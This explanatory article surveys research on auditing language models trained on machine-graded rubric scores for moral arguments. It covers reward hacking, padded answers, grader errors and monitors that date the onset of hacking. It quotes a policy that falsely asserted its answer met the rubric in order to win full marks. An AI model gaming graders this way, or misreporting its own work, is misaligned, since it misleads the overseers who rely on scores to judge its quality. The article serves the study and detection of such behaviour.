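# Held-Out Expert Audits of Moral Arguments Graded by Machines

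## What an expert audit of machine-graded moral arguments is

An expert audit of machine-graded moral arguments is a check on the training of a language model. Developers can train a model to write moral arguments by using a second program to score its attempts and rewarding those that score well. A high score may mean that the model argues better, or that it has picked up flaws that the scoring program overlooks. In an audit, trusted philosophers independently grade a small sample of the arguments, because they cannot read them all, and the developers compare the philosophers' grades with the program's.

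### How a model trains on scores

Researchers call the model being trained "the policy". An invented case illustrates its training. A donor gave a hospital two million dollars after the directors promised to build a children's burns unit. The directors now believe the money would save more lives in the emergency department. May they break the promise?

The developers first need a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer, each weighted by importance. Experts wrote and weighted 23,018 criteria for *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral cases, and a second expert reviewed every rubric. A rubric for the hospital might award 3 points for explaining what the donor was entitled to expect and weighing it against the patients' needs, 3 for comparing the health benefits of the two uses, 2 for considering whether future donors will trust the hospital, and 2 for considering a way to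 avoid the conflict, such as asking the donor for a release. It might also deduct 2 points for misstating the facts.

A proxy grader then applies the rubric. This is an automatic grader, usually another language model, whose score stands in for quality during training. It decides yes or no on each criterion. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained policies on MoReBench's rubrics and combined the decisions into a score between −1 and 1:

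$$r=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,j_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}-\frac{\sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,j_k}{\sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $j_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the argument meets it and 0 if not. An argument that meets the first three hospital criteria and gets its facts right scores 8/10, or 0.8.

In the most common kind of training, the policy writes a group of arguments on the same question, often eight. Suppose the grader scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the best argument is two standard deviations above average and the worst two are 1.33 below. The training software uses these differences to adjust the policy, making text like the best argument more probable and text like the worst less probable, then repeats the process with another question. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement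 Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes how developers often add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting version. The policy receives only the scores, with no explanation of why one argument beat another.

Some developers don't use weighted criteria. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a policy write eight arguments per dilemma and then grade them itself by comparing all 28 pairs in both orders. If the preferred argument changed with the order, they counted the pair as a tie. They used the overall preferences as the reward.

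### Why the grader is a proxy, and how it fails

It would take too long for philosophers to do all this scoring. In one set of experiments in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models for 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, or 307,200 answers in a single run. Experts who rated short philosophical critiques for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) needed about 5 to 15 minutes for each. At ten minutes per answer, scoring one run would take 51,200 hours, or roughly 25 years of one person's full-time work.

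Zhang and colleagues found OpenAI's GPT-5 too expensive to use as a grader during training, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate its decisions. The small model agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of MoReBench's everyday dilemmas and 69% of the cases that require reasoning within a particular ethical theory. The reward therefore came from a model imitating GPT-5, which was itself a substitute for the experts who wrote the criteria.

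In mathematics and programming, a computer can make up for the shortage of experts by checking a final answer or running the code. Moral questions cannot be checked this way. Cooper and colleagues call such questions conceptual, meaning that nobody has access to the true answer and there is no accepted method for settling the matter, yet people can make progress by weighing arguments. Their example is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Readers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is beside the point if the theory's defender has limited it to finite cases. Experts can thus recognise ways in which an argument is good or bad even when its conclusion is unsettled, and both rubrics and audits rely on this.

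Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy grader's score without the improvement that the score is meant to measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two routes to it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. First, the grader may misapply a criterion. In the hospital case, it might give the full 3 points to an argument that says the donor "had legitimate expectations" but never weighs them against anything. Second, the grader may apply every criterion correctly, but the rubric may leave something out. For example, it might have no criterion that penalizes an argument for treating "the donor would have agreed to the change" as if it meant "the donor agreed to the change", which is a serious mistake because hypothetical consent is not consent. Either way, the result is a defective argument, meaning one that the proxy grader scores highly despite a flaw that careful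 experts would count against it. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training makes a phrase more common if it happens to raise the score.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured both routes in medical and scientific training. The signs are harder to read in moral training. Zhang and colleagues printed six high-scoring answers about a fashion blogger under pressure to praise a poor dress. All six analysed the situation, listed the pros and cons of two options, and recommended a tactful but honest review with a private word to the brand. This may be sound advice, or it may be a pattern the policy learned because the rubric rewards it. Developers cannot tell which from the scores, and this kind of doubt leads them to consult philosophers.

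### Held-out audits and in-loop audits

In a held-out audit, experts grade a sample of arguments, and their grades are never used as reward. This differs from an in-loop audit, in which someone checks a sample of outputs during training and the result changes the reward. Either design could use the same 200 arguments and the same philosophers.

The trained policy writes 10,000 arguments on the hospital case. The proxy grader scores all of them, and philosophers grade 200, an audit rate of 2%. On those 200, the grader's average is 0.82 and the philosophers' average, on the same scale, is 0.61. The difference, 0.21, is the proxy–audit gap. This gap alone proves little, because the philosophers may simply be harsher markers. They therefore also grade a batch that the policy wrote before training, mixed in without labels. On that batch, the grader's average is 0.50 and the philosophers' is 0.48.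 After training, the grader's average is 0.32 higher and the philosophers' is 0.13 higher, so the philosophers' grades don't support about 59% of the apparent gain. Wang and colleagues compute the same ratio under the name "capture index", though their experiments replace the experts with two larger reward models, programs trained to predict which answers people prefer.

Developers may also use the audit to decide whether to stop training, go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the policy), or repair the rubric. For this decision, the pattern of disagreement matters more than its size. If the philosophers find that the grader awarded points for weighing that is missing from the argument, a stronger grader should help. If they keep finding the slide from hypothetical to actual consent, the rubric needs a new criterion. Sometimes the rubric lowers the scores of good work. Zhu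 and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, report that 44% of MoReBench's human-written rubrics broke the benchmark's own requirement of generality, and that models scored 18.4 points higher on average under rewritten rubrics.

Deterrence is a different aim, and it needs the in-loop design. Wang and colleagues audited each answer with a fixed probability. Unaudited answers kept their proxy score, while audited answers received the more trusted score, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated them by more than a set tolerance. The fine matters because audits are rare. Suppose the proxy grader gives a defective hospital argument 0.8 and the philosophers would give it 0.4. With a 2% audit rate and no fine, such arguments still earn 0.792 on average, so the audits would deter very little.

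A held-out audit cannot deter the policy, because the policy changes only through its rewards and the audit does not affect them. Two runs of the same training from the same random seed will produce identical policies, even if philosophers grade 200 arguments during only one of them. A model that knew about the audit and cared about being retrained might in theory act on that knowledge, but the update rule does nothing to teach it to. Developers, however, have a reason to pick a better grader if they expect philosophers to read their policy's work, and a bad result may lead them to discard the policy.

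Including the philosophers' grades in the reward gives them influence over the policy, but their grades are then no longer an independent check on it. If they have a weakness for confident prose, or for objections from their own corner of the field, the policy will also learn to exploit that, and their rising grades will no longer be clear evidence of better arguments. To get both deterrence and measurement, a project has to divide its experts' time between a sample whose grades count toward the reward and a second sample, preferably with different graders, whose grades don't.

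An audit also becomes less held-out each time developers use its results to change the training. If they rewrite the rubric after every audit until the philosophers stop complaining, they are fitting the policy to those philosophers by hand. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, where they trained a model to write research plans. During development, they tracked progress and chose a checkpoint using a stronger language model that supplied no reward. To save time and money, they used human experts only once, at the end, so the expert grades influenced none of the earlier choices.

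### Choices in setting up an audit

An audit can rely mainly on one grader or divide the work among several. Cooper and colleagues took most of their ratings from one person, who supplied 946 of the 1,458, and used five others as a cross-check. This makes the ratings more consistent but ties the results to one person's judgement. Goel and colleagues divided the work among 25 experts, with three assigned to each of 100 research goals. Each comparison took 45 minutes, for a total of 225 hours. At ten minutes per argument, the hospital sample would take one philosopher about 33 hours, or a panel of three about 100 hours combined. The people who wrote the rubric are a poor choice for the panel, because they may overlook the same things when grading that they left out of the rubric.

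What graders are shown can affect their judgments. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique, though they concede that a machine's authorship is often obvious. The human audit in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covered 100 reserved science questions. It hid the models' names and shuffled the order of the two answers, but showed the annotator a reference answer and the titles of the rubric's criteria. Showing the rubric is a reasonable way to catch a grader that misapplies it, but a bad way to discover what the rubric lacks, because it directs attention to the listed items. The hospital's philosophers could grade each argument as a whole before opening the rubric. The proxy grader's score should stay hidden throughout.

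The average from a random audit is an estimate for all 10,000 arguments, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. A targeted audit picks arguments by a rule, such as the highest scores or the widest disagreement between two graders. Wang and colleagues targeted disagreement, auditing answers that one proxy scored well above another. With a good rule, a targeted audit should find more defective arguments per hour of reading, but the share of bad arguments in its sample is a poor estimate of their share in the whole. The 200 audited arguments could be split, say 150 chosen at random and 50 by rule, as long as nobody pools the two groups when computing the gap.

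It is best to decide how to respond to a bad result before anyone sees it, because developers who have just paid for a training run have an incentive to dismiss the philosophers' judgments. The hospital project might commit in advance that if more than half of the score gain lacks expert backing, it will return to the last checkpoint that passed and repair the rubric before resuming training. Wang and colleagues took a similar precaution, freezing their hypotheses, metrics and decision rules before each experiment and logging later changes.

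### No direct trial found

A literature search up to late 2026 found no published study in which philosophers audited a policy trained on scores for its moral arguments, though the search may have missed one. The closest study is by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who rewarded argument quality directly and found that the policy became more decisive without judging better. They tested their grader against human ratings only on arguments written by people, and they write that "no human evaluates the policy's arguments". Zhang and colleagues, who trained on expert-written moral rubrics, also report no human grading of the trained model's answers.

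The evidence therefore has to come from studies that each test one part. Goel and colleagues ran a held-out expert audit on plans for machine-learning research. Wang and colleagues made audits part of the reward, but they used programs as auditors and general chat prompts. Cooper and colleagues had experts grade philosophical arguments but did not train a policy on the grades. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), five experts judged language models' counterexamples to definitions of concepts and found many of them invalid. That study did not train on the experts' verdicts either.

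Combining these parts takes some care because not all expert judgments can be checked against results. Goel and colleagues could ask their experts which of two research plans would lead to better results, and in principle someone could carry out both plans to find out. But no later event will show which philosopher graded the argument correctly, whatever the hospital does with the donor's money.

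## Training experiments: how rubric scores part from quality

The closest measurements of reward hacking under rubrics come from medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues made the most complete one in May 2026. During training, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the policy's answers. The reward never included the panel's verdicts, so this was a held-out audit by machines.

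### Credit the answer did not earn

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times, once for each combination of question type (medical or scientific) and proxy grader (weak or strong). The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, is cheap to run. On answers from the model before this training, it agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and most of its errors were passing criteria it should have failed. In science, it wrongly passed a criterion in 19.8% of its decisions and wrongly failed one in 4.4%. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both subjects. All the graders used the same rubrics and instructions, so any gap between the proxy grader's score and the panel's must come from how the graders applied the criteria.

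To follow this gap through training, the researchers defined an exploitation rate, which is the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects. The policy answers the same 300 test questions every 25 training steps. A criterion is newly credited if the proxy grader passes it at this checkpoint but failed it at the one before. The rate at checkpoint $t$ is

$$E_t=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_{k,t}\,J_{k,t}}{\sum_k w_k\,N_{k,t}}$$

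Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_{k,t}$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J_{k,t}$ is 1 if all three panel models reject that credit. The sums run over every criterion of every test question. Suppose the policy's latest hospital argument gains 3 points for comparing the health benefits of the two uses and 2 for considering future donors' trust. All three panel models reject the first credit, but one accepts the second. Three of the five new points are unearned, so the rate is 60%.

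Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, most of the new credit went to things that no panel model found in the answers. Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better than the small one when trained on medical questions with the weak grader. Their rates both started near 39% and rose about 25 points.

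A grader that makes random errors will wrongly credit a few criteria at every checkpoint, even if the policy isn't changing, so the starting percentage doesn't measure hacking. The percentage can also rise because real gains become rarer while errors continue at the same rate. But an outside test suggests that the policy trained with the weak grader did get worse. Its score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

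### How graders misapply a criterion

Across the four runs, the proxy graders credited 53,447 criteria that were unmet by the panel's standard. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted these errors into three types, which the hospital case can illustrate.

Partial credit for compound criteria made up 36.0%. The hospital rubric gives 3 points for comparing the health benefits of a burns unit with those of the emergency department. The grader awards all 3 to an argument that counts the lives the emergency department would save but never mentions the burned children.

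In 34.6% of cases, the grader treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated. Suppose a criterion requires an explanation of why breaking a promise to a donor would wrong the donor even if patients gained from it. The answer contains only the claim that the money "is not the directors' to redirect", and the grader fills in the missing reason.

The other 29.4% came from imprecise matching, where the answer is on the right topic but makes a different point. For example, one criterion is met by considering whether to seek a release from the donor, but the argument proposes informing the donor of the directors' decision. A careless grader could mistake informing the donor for asking for a release.

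The mix of these mistakes hardly changed between subjects, between graders or over the course of training, even though the weak grader made about seven times as many as the strong one. A better grader therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds, so auditors can know in advance what to look for. The sorting was automatic, though, with GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, describing each failure and a smaller model assigning it to a type.

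The implicit cases may divide a panel of philosophers, who learn to read charitably and to supply a premise that an author obviously intends. Some would agree with the lenient grader about the directors' money, and others would want the reason stated. The panel should decide how charitably to read before it starts, or these disagreements will be mistaken for disagreements about quality.

A policy can also score well by claiming to include content that it leaves out. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found this in a policy first trained to imitate a larger model's answers. The larger model had been shown the rubrics and told to score as highly as possible. After the policy had trained on rubric scores for 600 more steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its science answers for mentioning the rubric or asserting their own correctness. In one answer to a request for a physics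 derivation, the policy described the derivation the answer supposedly contained, claimed the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and ended, "The response meets the rubric criteria." That answer got full marks, while a rival answer that wrote out the formulas got 0.648.

Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same grader regrade the flagged answers, telling it to ignore such claims and quote its evidence. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The inflated marks had also begun to stall training. In 41.2% of groups, all eight answers had full marks, so the policy could not learn from the rubric scores which answers were better.

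A second policy trained with the same grader and rubrics after a different first stage, in which it wrote its own answers and the larger model corrected its choice of each next word. Only 1.7% of its answers were flagged at step 600, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. How far a policy exploits a grader therefore depends partly on what the policy learned beforehand, so developers cannot predict it from the grader's error rate alone. Philosophers who read a few of the moral arguments would easily spot one that praises itself for weighing both sides.

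### Correct grading, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the untrained policy's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong grader, where misapplied criteria were fairly rare. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it.

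Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost ground:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that check whether an answer includes something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Under 9% went to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than foreseeing every way an answer can be padded, misleading or subtly false. During training, the policy's score rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first group of criteria and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. Its answers grew from about 2,100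 characters to 5,800. The hospital rubric has a similar imbalance, with 10 of its 12 points rewarding an argument for including something and only 2 penalizing it for getting something wrong.

This explanation rests on correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy with more weight on errors to see whether the decline went away. Also, the judges without a rubric were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. That is sound advice in medicine, but it disfavors the kind of answer the trained policy had learned to write, so the reversal might be smaller under a more neutral prompt.

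Training on rubrics does not always end this way. In a study by Goel and colleagues, human experts preferred the trained policy's research plan for 70% of research goals. Two features of the training may have helped. The researchers noticed early on that plans were growing longer, so they penalized any plan over a strict length limit. Their grader also gave no credit for a criterion if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, one of which was to have no overlooked flaws, so including the right material was not enough to earn credit.

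The same three models reversed their preference on most questions once the rubric was removed, so an audit's result can depend heavily on whether its graders work from the rubric. Philosophers who only re-apply the hospital rubric could confirm every point awarded to an argument that confuses hypothetical with actual consent, and report a proxy–audit gap of zero.

The medical experiment also suggests a simple check that doesn't use the rubric. The philosophers read two arguments on the same case, one from before training and one from after, and say which is better and why. If they prefer the old argument but the rubric scores the new one higher, the rubric is missing something, and their reasons should help show what.

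### When the scores separate

Developers who find a problem also want to know when it began, because they may be able to return to a checkpoint from before it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked this by having two models grade their policy's answers every 20 training steps. GPT-4o-mini, the proxy grader, supplied the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much per word, served only as a check. The test questions came from a harder part of HealthBench that the policy never saw in training.

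The proxy grader's score and the stronger grader's score both rose for about 240 steps. The stronger grader's score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the proxy grader's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. In a parallel run on science, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

Yang and colleagues allow for a harsher grader by relying on the shape of the curves rather than the size of the gap between them. Constant strictness lowers a whole curve but cannot make it turn downwards while the other keeps rising. The same reasoning could apply to philosophers who mark harshly, as long as they grade several checkpoints and keep their standards steady. The argument would fail if the stronger grader's penalty grew during training, for instance because it marked down the template-like style that the policy was adopting.

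The researchers' remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the score only some of the time. All answers to a question are still graded on the same criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair. With half the criteria dropped, the average score from the stronger grader over steps 400 to 600 was 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science than without dropout. The peak scores were about the same, so dropout mostly slowed the decline. In science the score still fell 16 points from its peak, and in medicine dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Nearly every configuration had just one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

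Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a warning signal that needs no second grader. They had the policy write answers after seeing the rubric, then compared the probability it gave those answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two probabilities converge. In all four runs, the signal followed the panel's score closely and peaked within 100 steps of it, while the proxy grader's score kept rising until the end or close to it. An audit team could use the signal to choose which checkpoints the philosophers should review. But it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it too misses anything the rubric omits.

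In all these runs, nobody knew for certain which weakness the policy was exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known weakness. They added 0.5 to an ordinary grader's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a friendly closing phrase, self-praise, or a particular layout. They could then track the ordinary score and the bonus separately. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had begun to inflate the average score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers.

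The policy exploited the planted weakness in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. By that logic, if a grader rewarded phrases such as "on the other hand", a policy writing moral arguments would quickly exploit this. Auditors might be slow to object, since good arguments use those phrases too.

Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested whether programs could use the training logs to find when the hacking began, without knowing what had been planted. The best was a language model agent that could choose which checkpoints to read and run its own calculations. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced checkpoints and judged each checkpoint separately. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores did not help. A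 warm closing phrase looks harmless in a single answer, and a reader can see the pattern only by noticing that early answers lacked the phrase and nearly all later ones have it.

For the same reason, inspecting only the latest top-scoring outputs is not enough, though an auditor with little time would naturally start there. By then the habit may be so common that it looks like the policy's normal style. Even an auditor who recognises it cannot tell from these outputs when it began. In an early trial, one agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and dated the onset to step 631, although the planted word had been spreading since about step 116. Developers who trusted that date would have gone back to a checkpoint that was already affected.

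The study recommends that human auditors instead start by identifying a suspicious habit, then measure how common it is at a few widely spaced checkpoints, find where it rises, and read more closely there. In the hospital project, philosophers might notice the slide from hypothetical to actual consent in the final arguments, then look for it in batches from steps 100, 200 and 300. They would need to hold back part of the 200-argument budget until they had finished the first readings.

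People can do the counting reliably once they know what to look for. Five of the researchers independently labelled 120 answers for a planted feature, without knowing which stage of training each came from, and any two of them gave the same label 85% of the time. They had a definition of the feature, but philosophers auditing a real policy would have to discover the habit first, which the study did not test. The planted features also leave visible traces in the text, whereas a bad inference about consent can be worded in many ways. The researchers expect subtler hacks to need closer comparison of meaning, or human readers.

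### From medical answers to moral arguments

The reference graders in these experiments were models, and they may share blind spots with the proxy graders they were checking. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the reference graders' judgments with labels from medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to criteria the experts passed and criteria they failed. The panel models scored between 79 and 81, which is about as well as experts agree with one another. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers high-stakes professional questions, two experts grading the same answers reached 81 on this measure.

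The strong proxy grader scored 80, however, so the experts' labels give no reason to trust a single panel model over it. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the new credits under the strong grader, and some of those rejections may be mistakes. The case against the weak grader, which scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, is firmer. The experts checked only individual criteria. No human compared whole answers from before and after training, so the finding that the untrained policy wrote better answers rests entirely on machine judgments.

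Agreement among several models is weak evidence that their scores match expert judgment. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which another model rewrote the rubric clauses that five machine graders disagreed on most. The graders then agreed with each other more, though not on every dataset, but their agreement with expert ratings showed no detectable change.

The subject matter also makes it unclear whether philosophers would reject the trained policy's moral arguments as firmly as the medical judges rejected the medical policy's answers. The medical policy declined partly because its longer answers made more claims, and more of them were false. A moral argument contains fewer statements that a judge can mark as simply wrong. When it grows longer, it may instead add weak considerations, which some philosophers will count as thoroughness.

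The one experiment on moral arguments in this group had no weighted rubric, so there is no exploitation rate to compare, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did record how their policy's writing changed. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more frequent, and the reward favoured them more than any other style feature the researchers tracked. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. The policy's verdicts on hard dilemmas also became steadier. After training, swapping the order of the two options changed its answer in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's slanted framing slightly more often. Their grader had agreed with human ratings of argument quality about as often as a model several times its size, so checking the grader before training would have given little warning.

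## Rating studies: how far experts agree on whole arguments

An audit compares the proxy grader's scores with philosophers' grades, so its result means little if other philosophers would have graded the same arguments very differently. Experts agree fairly well on single yes-or-no criteria, as PRBench found for professional questions, but grading a whole argument is harder. Two groups have measured agreement on overall grades, Cooper and colleagues for philosophical arguments and a team at Anthropic for research proposals, and their results differ a good deal.

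### What the raters score

Cooper and colleagues' dataset is called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). Each entry pairs a position with a critique meant to refute it. The positions come from books, magazines, online forums, student coursework and elsewhere, on subjects that include ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. In the 2025 paper, the dataset had 442 positions, 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. By August 2026 it had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). The detailed figures on agreement come from the 2025 version.

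Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
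| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

One position is that the hospital's directors may redirect the gift because the emergency department would save more lives. A critique denying that saving more lives can justify breaking a promise attacks a claim this position depends on, so its centrality is 1 even if it is poorly argued. A critique that disputes the price of one ambulance scores near 0 on centrality, even if it is right.

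Strength multiplied by centrality measures how far the critique refutes the position as a whole. The overall score starts from this product and rises for insight or falls for errors, vagueness and padding. Cooper and colleagues rely on the product because raters often differ in how they divide a judgment between the two scores. For example, a critique might say that a voting system fails an "extremely important" test that is in fact trivial. One rater may see a weak attack on a central claim and another a successful attack on a minor one, but the product is low in both cases.

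The rubric also has rules for cases where careful readers would otherwise disagree. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. They give an appeal to authority no credit for strength, and they give little or none to a point that anyone holding the position would obviously know already. Even with these rules, raters took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position and critique.

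### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One entry concerns an old question in moral philosophy, which is whether premises that only describe what is the case can ever establish what ought to be the case. The position offers an argument that is supposed to do this:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

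Both premises are descriptive, the position says, because one reports what a person believes and the other reports whether her beliefs are true.

The raters read this text and then a two-sentence critique. According to the critique, the conclusion follows, but the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought" because premise 1 "already contains an 'ought'". Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper both rated the critique 0.00 overall, and Chi Nguyen rated it 0.05. All three gave it full marks for centrality and clarity, since it addresses the core of the position and is easy to understand. But the critique is wrong, because premise 1 reports a belief, and a reader who thinks nobody has moral obligations can still accept that Aunt Dahlia thinks otherwise.

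Another critique of the same argument opens in nearly the same words and reaches the same verdict, but it faults premise 2. For the argument to work, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs must be true, including her beliefs about what people ought to do. Anyone who accepts premise 2 is therefore committed to doing whatever she thinks they ought to do, and that is a moral claim. The same three people rated this critique 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. A defender might reply that a claim about which beliefs are true is descriptive whatever the beliefs are about, and agreement among three colleagues can't settle whether that is right. But the defender, too, would have to reject the first critique.

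Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the first critique 0.9. The critique fails because premise 1 describes what someone believes. The model's written reasoning included this point and called the premise "grammatically descriptive", but then concluded that the premise "smuggles in" moral content and credited the critique with spotting a well-known fallacy. This was one of the model's largest errors in the dataset, although Cooper and colleagues call the pattern fairly typical of models that reach a verdict without much thought.

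A proxy grader could make the same mistake even when using a rubric. Both critiques would seem to satisfy a criterion such as "identifies the hidden moral premise", and only a grader who works through the argument would see that one of them identifies the wrong premise. Philosophers routinely work through arguments this way, so an audit should catch this kind of defect.

### Agreement before and after discussion

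Most entries are less clear-cut. To measure disagreement across all seven scores, Cooper and colleagues combine the differences between two raters into a single distance:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L={}&0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}|+0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{strength}\times\text{centrality}}|+0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}|\\
&+0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}|+0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}|+0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|
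\end{aligned}
$$

Each $\Delta$ is the difference between the two raters on that score. If the human rater found a critique very unclear, only clarity and the overall score count. On the first Aunt Dahlia critique, Nguyen's rating differs from Cooper's by 0.045, while Opus 4's differs by 0.73.

Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 critiques, and their ratings differed by 0.139 on average. Nguyen's ratings differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.151, and Alexander Kastner's by 0.159. On the same three sets of critiques, the ratings of GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from Cooper's by 0.204 to 0.211 on average. Working separately, the other three experts thus agreed with Cooper more closely than the model did, but not closely enough to be interchangeable.

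The researchers then studied what discussion adds. Four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated 43 and 23 of them, all without seeing one another's scores. They then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, spending seven to eight hours in two meetings and more time in writing. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument itself, not just because others disagreed. The table shows how far various ratings were from the average of the final ratings.

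| Ratings | Average distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters, first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper, after rechecking her own ratings | 0.077 |
| Individual raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Some convergence is built into this comparison, because each person's final rating is part of the average. The comparison also can't show that the raters converged on the right answer. Still, the row for Cooper's rechecked ratings is useful to anyone planning an audit. She rechecked nearly all her ratings before any discussion or sight of others' scores, and this moved them at least 70% of the way to her final ratings. She could consult the best models' judgments, but felt that they helped much less than taking a second look. Part of the gain may have come from bringing old ratings into line with a revised rubric,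 and all these figures are rough because they are based on only 52 critiques.

Rereading takes much less time than meeting. At the pace of those meetings, the three philosophers on the hospital panel would need about 29 hours to discuss all 200 arguments. That adds up to about 86 hours of paid time among them, on top of the 100 they spent grading. They could instead reread and check their own grades first, then discuss only the arguments on which their grades still differ widely.

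By the end, the vast majority of large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. That is still a lot for one argument, and more than the 0.21 gap between the grader and the philosophers in the hospital example. Random differences of this size tend to cancel out over a large enough sample, but a consistent difference in strictness does not.

### One main rater and a ceiling of 0.85

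LMCA now scores models on a slightly different measure, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall rating, multiplied by 100. A model that reproduced the human ratings perfectly would score 100, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85 because the human ratings contain some noise. They base this estimate on about 50 critiques that four to six people had rated.

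A simple model shows why noise sets a limit. Suppose each rating is the critique's real quality plus a random error. Then even a judge who knew the real quality could correlate with the ratings only up to

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance in quality and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors. A ceiling of 0.85 means that the fraction under the root is about 0.72, so roughly 28% of the variation in the ratings is noise.

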